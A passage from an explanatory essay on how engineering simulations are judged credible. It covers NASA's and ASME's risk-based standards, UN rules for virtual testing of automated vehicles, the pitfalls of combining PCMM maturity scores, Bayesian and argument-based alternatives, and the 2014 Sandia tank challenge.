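NASA starts with two five-point ratings. One is how far the decision depends on the simulation, from "negligible", when there are ample tests of the real system, to "controlling", when the simulation is the only evidence. The other is how bad the consequences could be, from negligible to catastrophic. Of the 25 combinations, 6 are red, and simulations in this group are clear candidates for the whole standard. For the 9 yellow combinations, managers and a Technical Authority, an official who must also approve any relaxation of the rules, decide together whether to apply it. For the 10 green ones, there is no pressing reason to apply it.

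This matrix determines whether a project should follow the standard, but NASA sets no minimum level for any factor. Each project has to record its own thresholds, so two equally dangerous projects can have different ones.

*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, uses the same two considerations to determine how much evidence a team needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote it for medical devices. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration helped start the effort because disagreement over how much evidence was enough to validate a model had held back the use of simulation, particularly in regulation.

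Under V&V 40, a team first states the question and the simulation's role in answering it. The team then rates the simulation's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, which together form the "model risk". Next, it sets a goal for each credibility factor, such as numerical error or the relevance of the validation tests, and higher risk calls for more demanding goals. The standard includes example grades for each factor, but teams can write their own, so one company's middle grade may differ from another's.

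ASME (2026) published a worked example on the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone. Trays come in several sizes, and the simulation identifies the worst-case size for fatigue testing. The laboratory test still shows whether that tray survives, so the simulation has less influence than if it replaced the test. It still has some influence, because if it identifies the wrong size, the weakest tray is never tested.

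The method has spread beyond devices. CMAC, a British centre for research on medicines manufacturing, uses the same two ratings in its *Stage 3* guidance to set the required credibility. Its *Stage 6* has the team review its evidence against a plan made beforehand, which makes it harder to lower a goal after seeing the results.

In the car industry, prostep ivip's *Guard Rails for "Simulation Credibility Standards and Recommendation"* (2024) also derives criticality from consequence and influence. prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) adds four credibility levels, from "Trend Behavior" to "Virtual Product Verification & Validation". Judging by their names, the levels seem to range from simulations that only need to show which way a result will move to simulations that replace physical tests. IRT SystemX sets a minimum score in each of its five areas, based on how critical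 the simulation is, how far the design has progressed, and whether the model will become part of a larger one.

V&V 40 needs only a rough risk rating, not the expensive analysis that Oberkampf and colleagues wanted to avoid. It uses the rating only to set the credibility goal, so a change in risk doesn't make the evidence look better or worse. But a company that rates its simulation's influence as low gives itself less work, so an outsider should check the risk rating before looking at the evidence.

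### Rules for automated vehicles

Some traffic situations are too rare or too dangerous to stage, so makers of automated cars do part of their testing with a virtual toolchain. This is a set of linked programs that can simulate the car, its sensors, the road and other traffic.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles includes criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, especially those from virtual toolchains. Barbedienne and colleagues describe the rules as covering the team's experience, the proof it offers and the traceability of its documents. They found the regulation useful but general and qualitative. In 2024 the European Commission's research centre published a guide to the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance,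 where a human remains responsible for the car, also has an annex of credibility principles for toolchains.

On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. The rules consist of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries to write into their own law.

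Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

UN News (2026) says that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, summarises what the draft of the global technical regulation asked of manufacturers:

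- describe each toolchain, including its scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- document estimates of the numerical error
- review the results of validation tests and explain any difference between simulation and reality

London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulations, and so has an interest in reading the rules as making simulation compulsory. But the list agrees with the official record, as far as that record goes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a June amendment that put the duty to document each toolchain's scope and limitations in its own paragraph.

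The list covers much the same ground as the PCMM, including numerical error, validation and uncertainty, but it has no levels. It also sets no threshold for accuracy or detail; quality need only be in proportion to risk. This fits the rest of the rules. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is safe. The car must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

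The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from an October meeting where the European Commission set out testing and credibility matters that the first versions had not addressed. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and some instructions have no matching requirement. A new standard from the International Organization for Standardization may fill part of the gap. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November that the standard gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy.

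### Who grades, and what follows a shortfall

| Scheme | What it grades | What sets the required level | Who grades | If the simulation falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMM | Mainly the work of testing one simulation for one use | The project team, ideally with its customer | The project team | The table shows the gap |
| NASA 7009B | The simulation and, separately, its results | The project's own thresholds | The project, with oversight by the Technical Authority | The decision maker gets an explicit warning |
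| ASME V&V 40 | The evidence for one use | Model risk | The developer, and a regulator if the evidence goes to one | The team gathers more evidence or gives the simulation a smaller role |
| UN Regulation 185 | The toolchain, as support for a safety case | Proportion to risk | The manufacturer, then an approval authority | The authority can withhold approval |

A NASA warning must include at least a rough estimate of how much the problem matters. If a team uses a simulation outside the conditions in which it has been tested, it must state alongside the results which limit it exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect. The decision maker may still go ahead. That is reasonable because NASA sometimes has no better evidence to wait for, but it only works if the decision maker takes the warning seriously.

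### One braking simulation, four verdicts

Suppose a carmaker simulates how far its driverless car travels while braking from 50 km/h. On a dry road the simulation gives 12.0 m and track tests average 12.3 m. On a wet road it gives 16 m and the tests average 18 m. All four figures are uncertain by half a metre either way. The team ran the tests carefully, but nobody outside the company has reviewed them.

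The company is considering either using the simulation to choose which wet-road situations to stage on the test track, or dropping the remaining wet-road track tests and relying on the simulation instead.

The dry-road ranges overlap, but the wet-road ranges don't. Under NASA's standard, validation can therefore reach level 2 on the dry-road results, but probably not level 3, which requires agreement over much of the car's operating range. Wet roads are outside the conditions in which the model has matched reality, so the simulation needs a warning label whether it is used to replace the tests or to choose them. Replacing the tests falls in the red part of the matrix, because a mistake could kill someone, while choosing them is probably yellow. A manager who has read the warning may still accept the simulation in place of the tests.

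Under V&V 40, the team can set modest goals if the simulation only chooses the tests, because the track tests still show whether the car stops in time. An error of 2 m in every wet-road case wouldn't change which case is worst, so the simulation could pass if the team shows that the error is consistent. If the simulation replaces the tests, the goal for wet-road agreement should be strict, and the model would miss it. The team would then have to improve its tyre model or limit the simulation to dry roads.

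Under the UN rules, the manufacturer has to record the wet-road weakness and explain the 2 m difference. The rules set no limit on this difference. An approval authority would have good reason to reject the simulation as a replacement for the tests, but another might accept it if the manufacturer added a 3 m safety margin.

This validation work might well score a 2 on the PCMM, since the team measured the wet-road error carefully. It would miss a 3 because it lacked independent review, not because of the size of the error.

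### Taking the developer's word

The company in this example reported its wet-road error honestly. Barbedienne and colleagues criticise credibility frameworks for depending on such honesty. They call the PCMM, NASA's standard, prostep ivip's framework and the IRT SystemX questionnaire "largely declarative", because the scores rest on what developers report about themselves, with little independent checking.

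They consider it a particular weakness when a supplier provides the model. To protect their know-how, suppliers often deliver a compiled file that the carmaker can run but not read. The carmaker then can't inspect the code to check a supplier's claim of a high verification score. It could compare the model's output with its own measurements, but early in a design there may be nothing to measure.

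Romain Barbedienne works at IRT SystemX and is the first author of the white paper that contains its questionnaire. The criticism is more convincing because it covers work the group has an interest in defending. But it is based on comparing the frameworks on paper, and the group gives no example of a supplier who inflated a score, so how often this happens is unknown.

The criticism is also slightly unfair to the two American scales. The PCMM requires independent review for level 3 in every row. NASA's scale requires it for level 3 of its review factors, and for level 4 the reviewers must also grade the evidence themselves and reproduce the outcomes. A supplier could hardly mislead reviewers who rerun its validation. But NASA doesn't require a technical review. A project can skip it, report a 0 for that factor and proceed, so the strongest check applies only to teams that choose it.

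Vehicle approval under Regulation 185 requires an outside check, but the authority has few definite criteria. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a toolchain that satisfies one lenient authority can support sales in many countries. Under the global technical regulation, who does the checking depends on national law. In the United States, for example, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

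An outside authority that only reads documents still relies largely on the manufacturer's account. Regulation 185 also provides for confirmatory tests, but according to a European Commission note on GlobalAutoRegs, these can be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities. If the assessor used the carmaker's braking simulation, the simulated car would again stop 2 m too soon on a wet road. A few runs on a real wet track would be a much better test. Monitoring cars in service doesn't depend on the toolchain either, but it would reveal the error only after the cars were on public roads.

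## Combining scores into an overall judgement

Whoever grades a simulation, the manager has to make one decision from several scores. A weapon or a car also has many parts, often with a separate simulation for each, so a large programme can collect dozens of scores. Managers then tend to ask for a single overall score, but Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend against giving them one.

Their reason is that levels can be ranked within an element but not across elements. Level 2 for code verification is better than level 1 for code verification, but nobody can say whether it is better than level 1 for validation. They compare averaging the six scores to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strengths of its links. If five links can each hold a tonne and the sixth can hold nothing, the average is 833 kg, but the chain can't hold any weight.

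They also knew from experience that managers' pressure for a summary can be irresistible, which is why they suggest the minimum, average and maximum as a fallback. Their example is a system with four subsystems:

| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
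| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The 24 scores add up to 25.5, so the average is about 1.1. The lowest score is 0 and the highest is 2, so the triple of minimum, average and maximum is [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The minimum is included so that the manager will ask where the 0 came from.

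The manager does need to ask, because the triple leaves out a lot. The table has three zeros, and if the teams raised two of them to 0.5, the triple would still be [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The rows are more informative. Neither kind of verification scores above 1 in any subsystem, while geometry never scores below 1. These teams have built fairly detailed models but done little to check the numerical work, and a manager could address that gap across all four subsystems at once.

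The chain analogy supports reporting the minimum and not the average, but the triple includes both. Strictly speaking, even the minimum breaks the rule against comparing elements, because picking the lowest of six scores assumes that a 1 means the same in every row. The minimum is still a useful warning, because a 0 means much the same in most rows, that the team is relying on judgement.

### How the labels change the ranking

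Averages have a further problem, which would remain even if all six elements were equally important. Suppose two projects have these scores, in the order of the table above:

- Project A: [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2]
- Project B: [3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 0]

Project A has done solid work on everything. Project B has a very detailed model and excellent experiments, but it has checked its numerical error only roughly and run the model only with fixed inputs. A's average score is 2.00 and B's is 1.83, so A seems to be ahead.

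The levels are only ordinal, so any four increasing numbers could represent them as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3 do. Someone who thinks each step up takes much more work than the last might use 0, 1, 3 and 7.

| | Average with labels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average with labels 0, 1, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Project B | 1.83 | 3.83 |

Now B is well ahead, although nobody on either project has done any more work. Weighting the elements doesn't help, because the weights still multiply arbitrary labels. Hills and colleagues seem to have been undecided about weights. Their list of the numbers an assessment must produce has the levels achieved, the target levels and then "Weights?".

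Some comparisons don't depend on the labels. If one project scores at least as high as another on every element, it is ahead. This comparison can't rank A and B, because each scores higher than the other on three elements. A manager can also count missed targets. With the targets from the PCMM report's worked assessment, [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3], A misses only the uncertainty quantification target, while B misses that and the solution verification target. Relabelling can't change this count, because it can't change whether a score reaches its target.

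### Radar plots

Sandia's teams usually summarised their scores in a radar plot, also called a Kiviat diagram, which has one spoke for each element or sub-element. The assessor marks each score on its spoke, with 0 at the centre, and joins the marks to make a polygon, where a weak element appears as a dent.

A plot with 25 spokes keeps all 25 scores. In an unpublished document from 2011, Pilch and colleagues considered replacing such plots with a single index and rejected the idea. Hills and colleagues repeat their two reasons: an index loses too much information, and it suggests a mathematical precision that is likely to deceive people.

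A radar chart can still mislead a manager who judges it by the polygon's size. With six evenly spaced spokes, the polygon's area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. That sum is 6 × (2 × 2) = 24 for project A and, in the order of the PCMM table, 9 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 16 for project B, so B's polygon is two-thirds the size of A's. Reordering the spokes so that B's scores run 1, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 raises its sum to 24, which makes the two polygons the same size. Alternating the 3s with the lower scores reduces it to 12. The area is therefore no more meaningful than the average, and only the dents, which mark low scores, are worth looking at. Hills and colleagues suggest plotting the gap between each score and its target, which draws attention to the dents.

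Hills and colleagues had no solution for combining whole assessments. A large programme may assess several simulations, or one simulation several times, and its teams may have altered the PCMM table to suit themselves. For instance, the programme to qualify parts without the Sandia Pulsed Reactor made two versions of the PCMM, one for physical tests and one for physical tests and computer simulation together. Hills and colleagues call the ability to combine such results meaningfully "coherence". They list it as a goal and say their procedure would help achieve it.

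### From levels to a probability

A probability avoids the labelling problem, because changing 0.8 to 0.95 changes what it means. Several nuclear engineering researchers have tried to calculate a probability from the evidence for a simulation. Lin and Dinh (2020) work through a complete case in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*. They complain that the PCMM's verbal descriptors can be obscure and lead to inconsistent maturity levels, especially when the experiments are much smaller than the real plant.

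The PCMM deliberately leaves adequacy out of its scores, but Lin and Dinh calculate it. They describe a simulation's adequacy with three items: the scenario (the situation it has to predict), the predictive capability (how well it can predict that situation), and the belief (a probability expressing how sure people are of that capability). The probability describes a state of knowledge, not the fraction of cases in which the simulation would be right.

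They calculate the belief with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows between them. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the statements that point to it. At the bottom of their network are three statements about an experiment:

- Relevance: the experiment involves the same physics as the scenario.
- Scaling: it covers the scenario's conditions, once engineers have allowed for differences in size.
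- Uncertainty: its measurement errors are small enough.

For example, suppose engineers want to predict the flow in a straight channel at a Reynolds number of 5,000. This number compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, and flows with the same number behave alike at different sizes. An experiment in a curved pipe isn't relevant. One in a straight pipe is relevant, but it fails on scaling if it only covers Reynolds numbers from 10 to 1,000. One that covers 100 to 10,000 passes on scaling but is still no use if its measurement error is twice the flow speed.

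These three statements point to a fourth, that the data apply to the scenario. Lin and Dinh use these probabilities:

| Relevant? | Scaling sufficient? | Measurement error acceptable? | Probability that the data apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.05 |
| No | Either | Either | 0 |

The next statement up is that the simulation is adequate. Its probability is 1 if the data apply and the simulation matched them, 0.3 if the data apply but the simulation didn't match them, and 0.25 if the simulation matched data that don't apply.

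Suppose a simulation matches an experiment that is relevant and well measured but fails on scaling. The data then apply with probability 0.2. If they apply, the probability that the simulation is adequate is 1, and if they don't, it is 0.25. The overall belief that the simulation is adequate is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

A simulation that fails a fair test gets 0.3, while one that passes an unfair test gets 0.25. This seems hard to justify, because failing a fair test is direct evidence against a simulation, while passing an unfair one is at worst no evidence. But a reader can find these two numbers and object to them, which is much harder when an expert just says that the simulation is adequate.

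### The flooding case

Lin and Dinh applied the network to a flood scenario at a nuclear power plant, in which water damages a building, enters a room and stops the emergency diesel generators. They wanted to know whether Neutrino, a program that represents water as many moving particles, could predict the force of the water on the structures. They counted an error of up to 20% as acceptable.

They compared the program with two experiments. In one, a dam breaks and the water hits a fixed object, and the program's error was 3.6%. In the other, solid objects fall or float in water, and the errors were 5.5% and 4.4%. All three errors are well within the limit, but the experiment with moving objects was too small to represent the flood.

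The dam-break experiment alone gave a belief of 100% that the simulation was adequate, and the moving-objects experiment alone gave 36%. To combine them, Lin and Dinh weighted the dam break at 0.73 and the moving objects at 0.27:

0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 36% ≈ 83%

Because this is a weighted average, adding the second experiment lowered the belief from 100% to 83%, even though the program did well in both. An experiment too small to be informative should leave the belief roughly unchanged, but in this network its lack of information counts as a partial reason to think the simulation inadequate. The 100% is just as doubtful, since it rests on one experiment whose data Lin and Dinh had read off published graphs, with no information about the measurement error.

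The weights also have problems. Lin and Dinh calculate them from ratings of each experiment's quality, importance and scaling. Putting the listed ratings into their formula gives weights of about 0.85 and 0.15, which would make the combined belief about 90%. They also seem to have swapped two of the ratings. Their scale gives higher numbers to better-characterised measurements, but they gave the dam break 0.1 and the moving objects 0.01, even though the experimenters had repeated the moving-object runs to find the error.

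Most of the inputs to the case are judgements or assumptions:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Error against each experiment | 3.6%; 5.5% and 4.4% | Comparison with measurements |
| Scaling of each experiment | Sufficient; insufficient | Calculation, after experts chose what to compare |
| Probability that imperfect data apply | 0.6, 0.2 or 0.05 | Arbitrary, by Lin and Dinh's own account |
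| Weights of the two experiments | 0.73 and 0.27 | Lin and Dinh's ratings |
| Largest error if the simulation is inadequate | 100% | Assumption |
| Cost of light, moderate and severe damage | $10, $50 and $100 | Invented for illustration |

For the last two rows, Lin and Dinh estimate what the belief is worth in money. They add a 20% error to the predicted force if the simulation is adequate and 100% if it isn't, and weight the two errors by the belief that it is adequate. At 83% belief, the added error is about 34%. All 60 waves in the simulated flood then cause moderate damage, with an expected loss of $50. For comparison, they assume that an ordinary verbal assessment of the two experiments would leave people with 50% belief. The added error is then 60%, 26 of the waves cause severe damage, and the expected loss is $71.67.

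Lin and Dinh conclude that the network reduces the expected loss by 30%. But the flood does the same damage whatever anyone believes about the simulation, so only the estimate of the loss has fallen. The same calculation gives an even lower loss, $36, for someone who trusts the simulation completely, so it can't show that an assessment is worth having.

Lin and Dinh acknowledge much of this. They call the study a scoping exercise and report a colleague's objection that they had combined belief and prediction arbitrarily, and so might not have reduced the uncertainty at all. They also varied the weight on the dam break from 0.44 to 1, which gave beliefs from 64% to 100%. When they treated the scaling of both experiments as unknown, the belief fell to 71%. These results are more useful than the 83%, because they show that the team should check the scaling analysis and the weights first.

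### Other ways to get a number

Nam Dinh also worked with Athe on a framework that considers more kinds of evidence. *A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity* covers the results of validation tests, whether the data apply, and the quality of the process that produced the evidence. Lin and Dinh largely leave out process quality.

Athe and Dinh set up the decision using the PCMM and the analytic hierarchy process, a general method for choosing weights. Experts compare the criteria two at a time and state how much more important one is than the other. With only two criteria, if validation results matter three times as much as process quality, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With more criteria, the method can catch contradictions between the comparisons, although consistent weights are still the experts' opinions. For example, an expert who rates validation three times as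 important as applicability, and applicability twice as important as process, should rate validation six times as important as process.

Assessors may also not know enough to give a probability. In *An Extension to the Predictive Capability Maturity Model to Assess Model Credibility*, Neal, Mullins and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. An assessor might put 0.5 on "adequate", 0.1 on "inadequate" and 0.4 on "don't know". An ordinary probability calculation would require dividing that 0.4 between "adequate" and "inadequate", and a manager could no longer tell how much of the result came from evidence and how much from ignorance.

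*Defining predictive maturity for validated numerical simulations* (Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal, 2009) instead combines quantities that engineers can measure into a predictive maturity index. These include discrepancy, which is the systematic disagreement between predictions and experiments, and coverage, which is how much of the range of intended conditions the experiments fill. For the heated slab, if the intended range of heating rates runs from zero to the regulation's 3,500 units, experiments that stop at 3,000 cover at most 86% of it.

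Using both discrepancy and coverage makes it harder for a team to look good by testing its model only where it works well, because the discrepancy could be tiny but the coverage would be poor. Both are also quantities with fixed units, so the labelling problem doesn't arise. Someone still has to decide how much extra coverage makes up for a larger discrepancy, though, and neither quantity shows whether anyone has checked the code for bugs.

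Industry has shown some interest in these methods. In *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, Lane, Gorman and colleagues carried out a feasibility study with GOTHIC, a program for analysing heat and fluid flow in nuclear plants. They argue that expert judgement may be good enough for familiar uses of such a program but not for new kinds of reactor, where nobody has the relevant experience. A numerical method might also show which existing experiments apply to a new design and which new ones would be most valuable.

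Lane and colleagues tried the method on one separate-effects test and one more complex integral test. Engineers had already compared GOTHIC with both tests and knew it was adequate for them, so the method's result could be checked against a known answer. That is a sensible way to start, but a method that always rated GOTHIC adequate would have passed. They would also need to test it on cases where GOTHIC is known to do badly.

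New reactors are also a difficult target because Lin and Dinh's probabilities for imperfect data came from expert knowledge, which Lane and colleagues say is missing for a new design. A network that organises expert knowledge can't fill the gaps in it.

### When credible models are joined

All these methods assess one simulation at a time, but engineers often connect several, so that one model's output becomes another's input. Barbedienne and colleagues conclude that no existing method can work out the credibility of the combined simulation from the credibility of its parts.

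One reason is that small errors add up. Suppose a carmaker calculates braking distance from models of brake pressure, brake-pad friction and the mass of the loaded car, each of which may be off by up to 5%. If the pressure and friction are both 5% too high and the mass is 5% too low, the predicted deceleration is 1.05 × 1.05 / 0.95 = 1.16 times the true value. The simulated car stops in 14% less distance than the real one, even though every model is within its limit.

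Connected models can also behave in ways that none of them does alone, especially when they affect each other. One model may also pass another inputs outside the range on which the second was tested. In the PCMM report's example, the 24 scores cover the four subsystems but not the connections between them.

The obvious remedy is to treat the assembled simulation as a new simulation and compare its results with tests of the whole system. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that the data for this often don't exist early in a design, and that suppliers and carmakers can't always share the data they have.

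They suggest measuring how much each model affects the output that matters. A team could then focus on the influential models and accept crude versions of those that hardly change the output. The result would hold only for the situations the team had simulated. For example, a tyre model may matter little in gentle braking on a dry road but a great deal in an emergency stop on a wet one.

They compare several methods that might measure this influence. The numbers of runs below assume 20 uncertain parameters, with 10 starting points for the Morris method and 1,000 samples for Sobol indices:

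| Method | How it works | Runs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | Change each parameter slightly and see how the output moves | 21 to 40 | Holds only near the chosen starting values |
| Morris method | Do the same from many random starting points | 210 | Ranks parameters but doesn't measure their effects precisely |
| Sobol indices | Divide the output's variance among the parameters and their combinations | About 22,000 | Expensive, and the parameters must be independent |
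| Kriging | Fit a fast statistical imitation of the simulation and analyse that | Depends on the simulation | Only as good as the imitation |
| Granger causality and lasso regression | Look for statistical links between the signals that pass between models | 1 | Can miss links that aren't linear |
| Ablation | Remove a part and see what changes | One for each part removed | Removing a model leaves the next one without an input |

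The methods that take the least computation can be badly wrong. In a local sensitivity analysis, a parameter may seem to have no effect because the output is at the bottom of a curve, where the slope is zero, even though a larger change in either direction would change the output a lot. The Morris method would probably detect the effect, since it starts from many different points.

A more basic difficulty is that the first four methods measure the influence of individual parameters, while the question is how much each whole model matters. If two of a tyre model's 30 parameters have a large effect and the rest have none, it isn't clear how influential the tyre model is. These methods also vary the parameters, whereas a team usually wants to know how much a model matters with its parameters at their normal values.

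Ablation is a useful way to test how much each part of a system matters. Researchers use it on neural networks, removing some of the artificial neurons to see whether the network's decisions change. A simulation with a missing model won't run, so Barbedienne and colleagues suggest swapping in a simpler or deliberately worse version. For example, a team could replace the detailed tyre model with a constant amount of grip. If the braking distance barely changed, the tyre model's accuracy would matter little for that use.

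They haven't yet tested this idea, and the result would depend on what replaces the tyre model. A constant grip value that happened to be about right for the road would make the tyre model seem unimportant. Trying several substitutes, including some bad ones, would reduce that risk. Even then, the team would learn only how much the answer depends on the tyre model, and would still need evidence that the model was right.

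### Written arguments instead of numbers

The alternative to combining scores is to explain in writing why the evidence justifies relying on the simulation. An assurance case does this in a fixed structure, dividing a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. One example is the safety case that makers of driverless cars must produce under the new UN rules. Authors often draw the structure as a diagram in goal structuring notation, with boxes for claims, reasoning and evidence.

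Lin and Dinh describe the parts of such an argument using a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Applied to the heated slab, it might look like this:

| Part | Purpose | The heated slab |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the author wants to establish | The formula is accurate enough to decide whether the slab meets the regulation |
| Data | The facts behind it | The formula matched experiments at heating rates of up to 3,000 |
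| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | A formula that works at 3,000 will work at 3,500 |
| Backing | Why anyone should believe the warrant | The same physics applies at both rates |
| Qualifier | How strongly the data support the claim | Probably |
| Rebuttal | When the argument fails | The material's conductivity changes with temperature, but the formula treats it as constant |

Anyone who reads this can see that the warrant is the weak point and that the rebuttal applies, because a higher heating rate makes the slab hotter. The manager would learn from a validation score of 1 or 2 that something was missing, but not what. An analyst can also use an argument to explain that a simplified shape does no harm, or that a validation result depends on a code check that nobody has done.

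Nuclear regulators already work partly in this way. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its assessors, *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods*, explains what they should expect in a plant operator's validation report when the operator uses a code to support a safety case. The assessor therefore judges the code as one part of an argument about the plant.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues wrote a safety case for a whole class of simulations. Boiling water in a reactor normally carries heat away quickly, but under some conditions the boiling changes and heat transfer drops sharply. Engineers use models of this change to set a plant's safety limits. The framework combines goal structuring notation with maturity levels, so the reviewer gets both a structure for the argument and a way to grade the evidence. This seems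 better than using either alone, because the levels stay attached to particular claims, where they are meaningful, and the reviewer doesn't have to average them.

Written arguments have disadvantages too. Lin and Dinh object that they depend heavily on expert opinion at every step, and that getting experts from different fields to agree can be expensive. Their own network depends on expert opinion just as much, but it requires experts to give figures that others can vary. A manager comparing 20 projects will also find 20 arguments much harder to use than 20 rows of scores. The developer usually writes the argument and has a strong incentive to leave out the most damaging rebuttal. The slab argument would look quite convincing without its last row, so it needs a reviewer who knows enough about the material to notice what is missing.

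A general framework like Kaizer and colleagues' reduces the work, because reviewers can settle the structure of the argument once and then discuss only the evidence for each new model. The commission was in a good position to write one because it had reviewed models of this kind since 1975. A laboratory with a one-off simulation has no such history and would have to work out the argument from scratch.

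## Whether higher scores mean more accurate predictions

Oberkampf and colleagues warned against assuming that a project that scores 2 makes more accurate predictions than one that scores 1, as a manager comparing the scores probably would. They expected the assumption to be true in most cases but gave no data to support this.

They recommend repeating the assessment during a project so that managers and funders can track its progress and see what their money has added. A funder who has paid for a year's work and sees a score go up will naturally, but mistakenly, take this to mean that the simulation has become more accurate.

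### The weld example

To show why this may be wrong, Oberkampf and colleagues imagine a project with scores of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], in the order of the PCMM table. The last 0, for uncertainty, means the team has run its model only with fixed inputs. The team then runs many simulations with different inputs and finds that the strength of a component's welded joints, which varies from one joint to the next, has a large effect on the result. The uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1, and the other five stay the same.

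Suppose the component has to carry 100 kilonewtons, and the original run, which assumed average welds, gave a strength of 120. The new runs might give anything from 90 to 150. The best estimate is still 120, so it is just as accurate as before. But the manager now knows that some components may break, and that the quality of the welds matters.

The extra work improved the team's calibration, which is how well its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. If a team says it is 90% sure of the range it gives for each prediction, about 90% of the measurements should fall inside their ranges. A team that predicts accurately is still badly calibrated if it claims more precision than it has, and one with large errors can be well calibrated if its ranges are wide enough to contain the truth as often as it says they will.

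PCMM scores seem more likely to track calibration than accuracy. In four of the six rows, a team scores higher mainly by looking for errors, and finding an error doesn't always remove it. Bugs are an exception, because a team normally fixes the ones it finds. The rows for geometry and physics might track accuracy more directly, but a detailed model with many poorly known inputs can still do worse than a simple one.

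### Questions that Sandia left open

In 2013 Pilch raised five questions about the PCMM, which Hills and colleagues printed at the end of their review:

- Does any version of it help analysts do better analysis?
- Does it help customers engage with simulation results and accept them?
- Does it help communicate how ready a simulation is?
- How can anyone measure its benefit against its cost?
- What should Sandia write about it into its recommended practices?

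Hills and colleagues said that their new version addressed the second and third questions, but that they would need experience with it to know whether it worked. They described the other three as "yet to be answered". None of the five questions mentions accuracy. The first comes closest, since a better analysis would presumably have more accurate predictions or better calibrated uncertainties.

By then, Sandia was already drafting the recommended practices to support work on two nuclear weapons, the B61-12 and the W88 Alt. The practices called for a PCMM assessment wherever simulation contributed significantly to a high-consequence decision, although no one had yet measured the method's benefits. One of the four pilot teams had asked for real case studies because it thought people would not put in serious effort until someone had shown that the PCMM was useful.

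No published study appears to compare PCMM scores with measured prediction errors across a group of projects. The data would be hard to get, because many of the scored simulations concern nuclear weapons and because people rely most on simulation when they can't run the test that would reveal the error.

### The mystery tanks

Contests avoid some of these problems, because several teams work on the same question and can publish their answers. *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge*, by Hu and Orient, sets out a problem designed to resemble Sandia's real projects. An invented company stores a "mystery liquid" under pressure in many tanks. No tank has ever failed, but in a routine safety test, one tank's measurements exceed a specification. The company wants to know whether it must replace the tanks.

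Participants received a computer model of a tank, along with data on the metal, the liquid and some whole tanks. They had to predict the probability of failure at the maximum load, account for the uncertainty, and judge how credible their prediction was. Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, listed the answers of six groups:

| Predicted probability of failure | Qualification |
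|---|---|
| 0.0075 and 0.0068 (two groups) | High uncertainty |
| Between 0 and 0.0034 | None listed |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 99% confidence |
| 0 | Low credibility for the simulation |
| No prediction | Data too poor |

If the company had 1,000 tanks, all at maximum load, the highest estimate would mean seven or eight failures. The lowest non-zero estimate would mean practically none, however many tanks the company owned. Hu reports in a poster about the event, *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, that some participants chose to replace the tanks, some chose to keep them and others made no decision.

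These answers can't all be right. For example, 0.0075 lies outside the range of 0 to 0.0034. If either of the two highest estimates is roughly correct, the estimate from the group with 99% confidence was too low by a factor of more than ten trillion.

The range of 0 to 0.0034 matches the entry by Voyles, Roy and colleagues (2016), whose team included Oberkampf. They concluded that the tanks were unsafe because the probability of failure could be as high as 0.0034. Their range also includes zero, which would mean perfectly safe tanks, so their conclusion depends on judging the tanks by the worst case.

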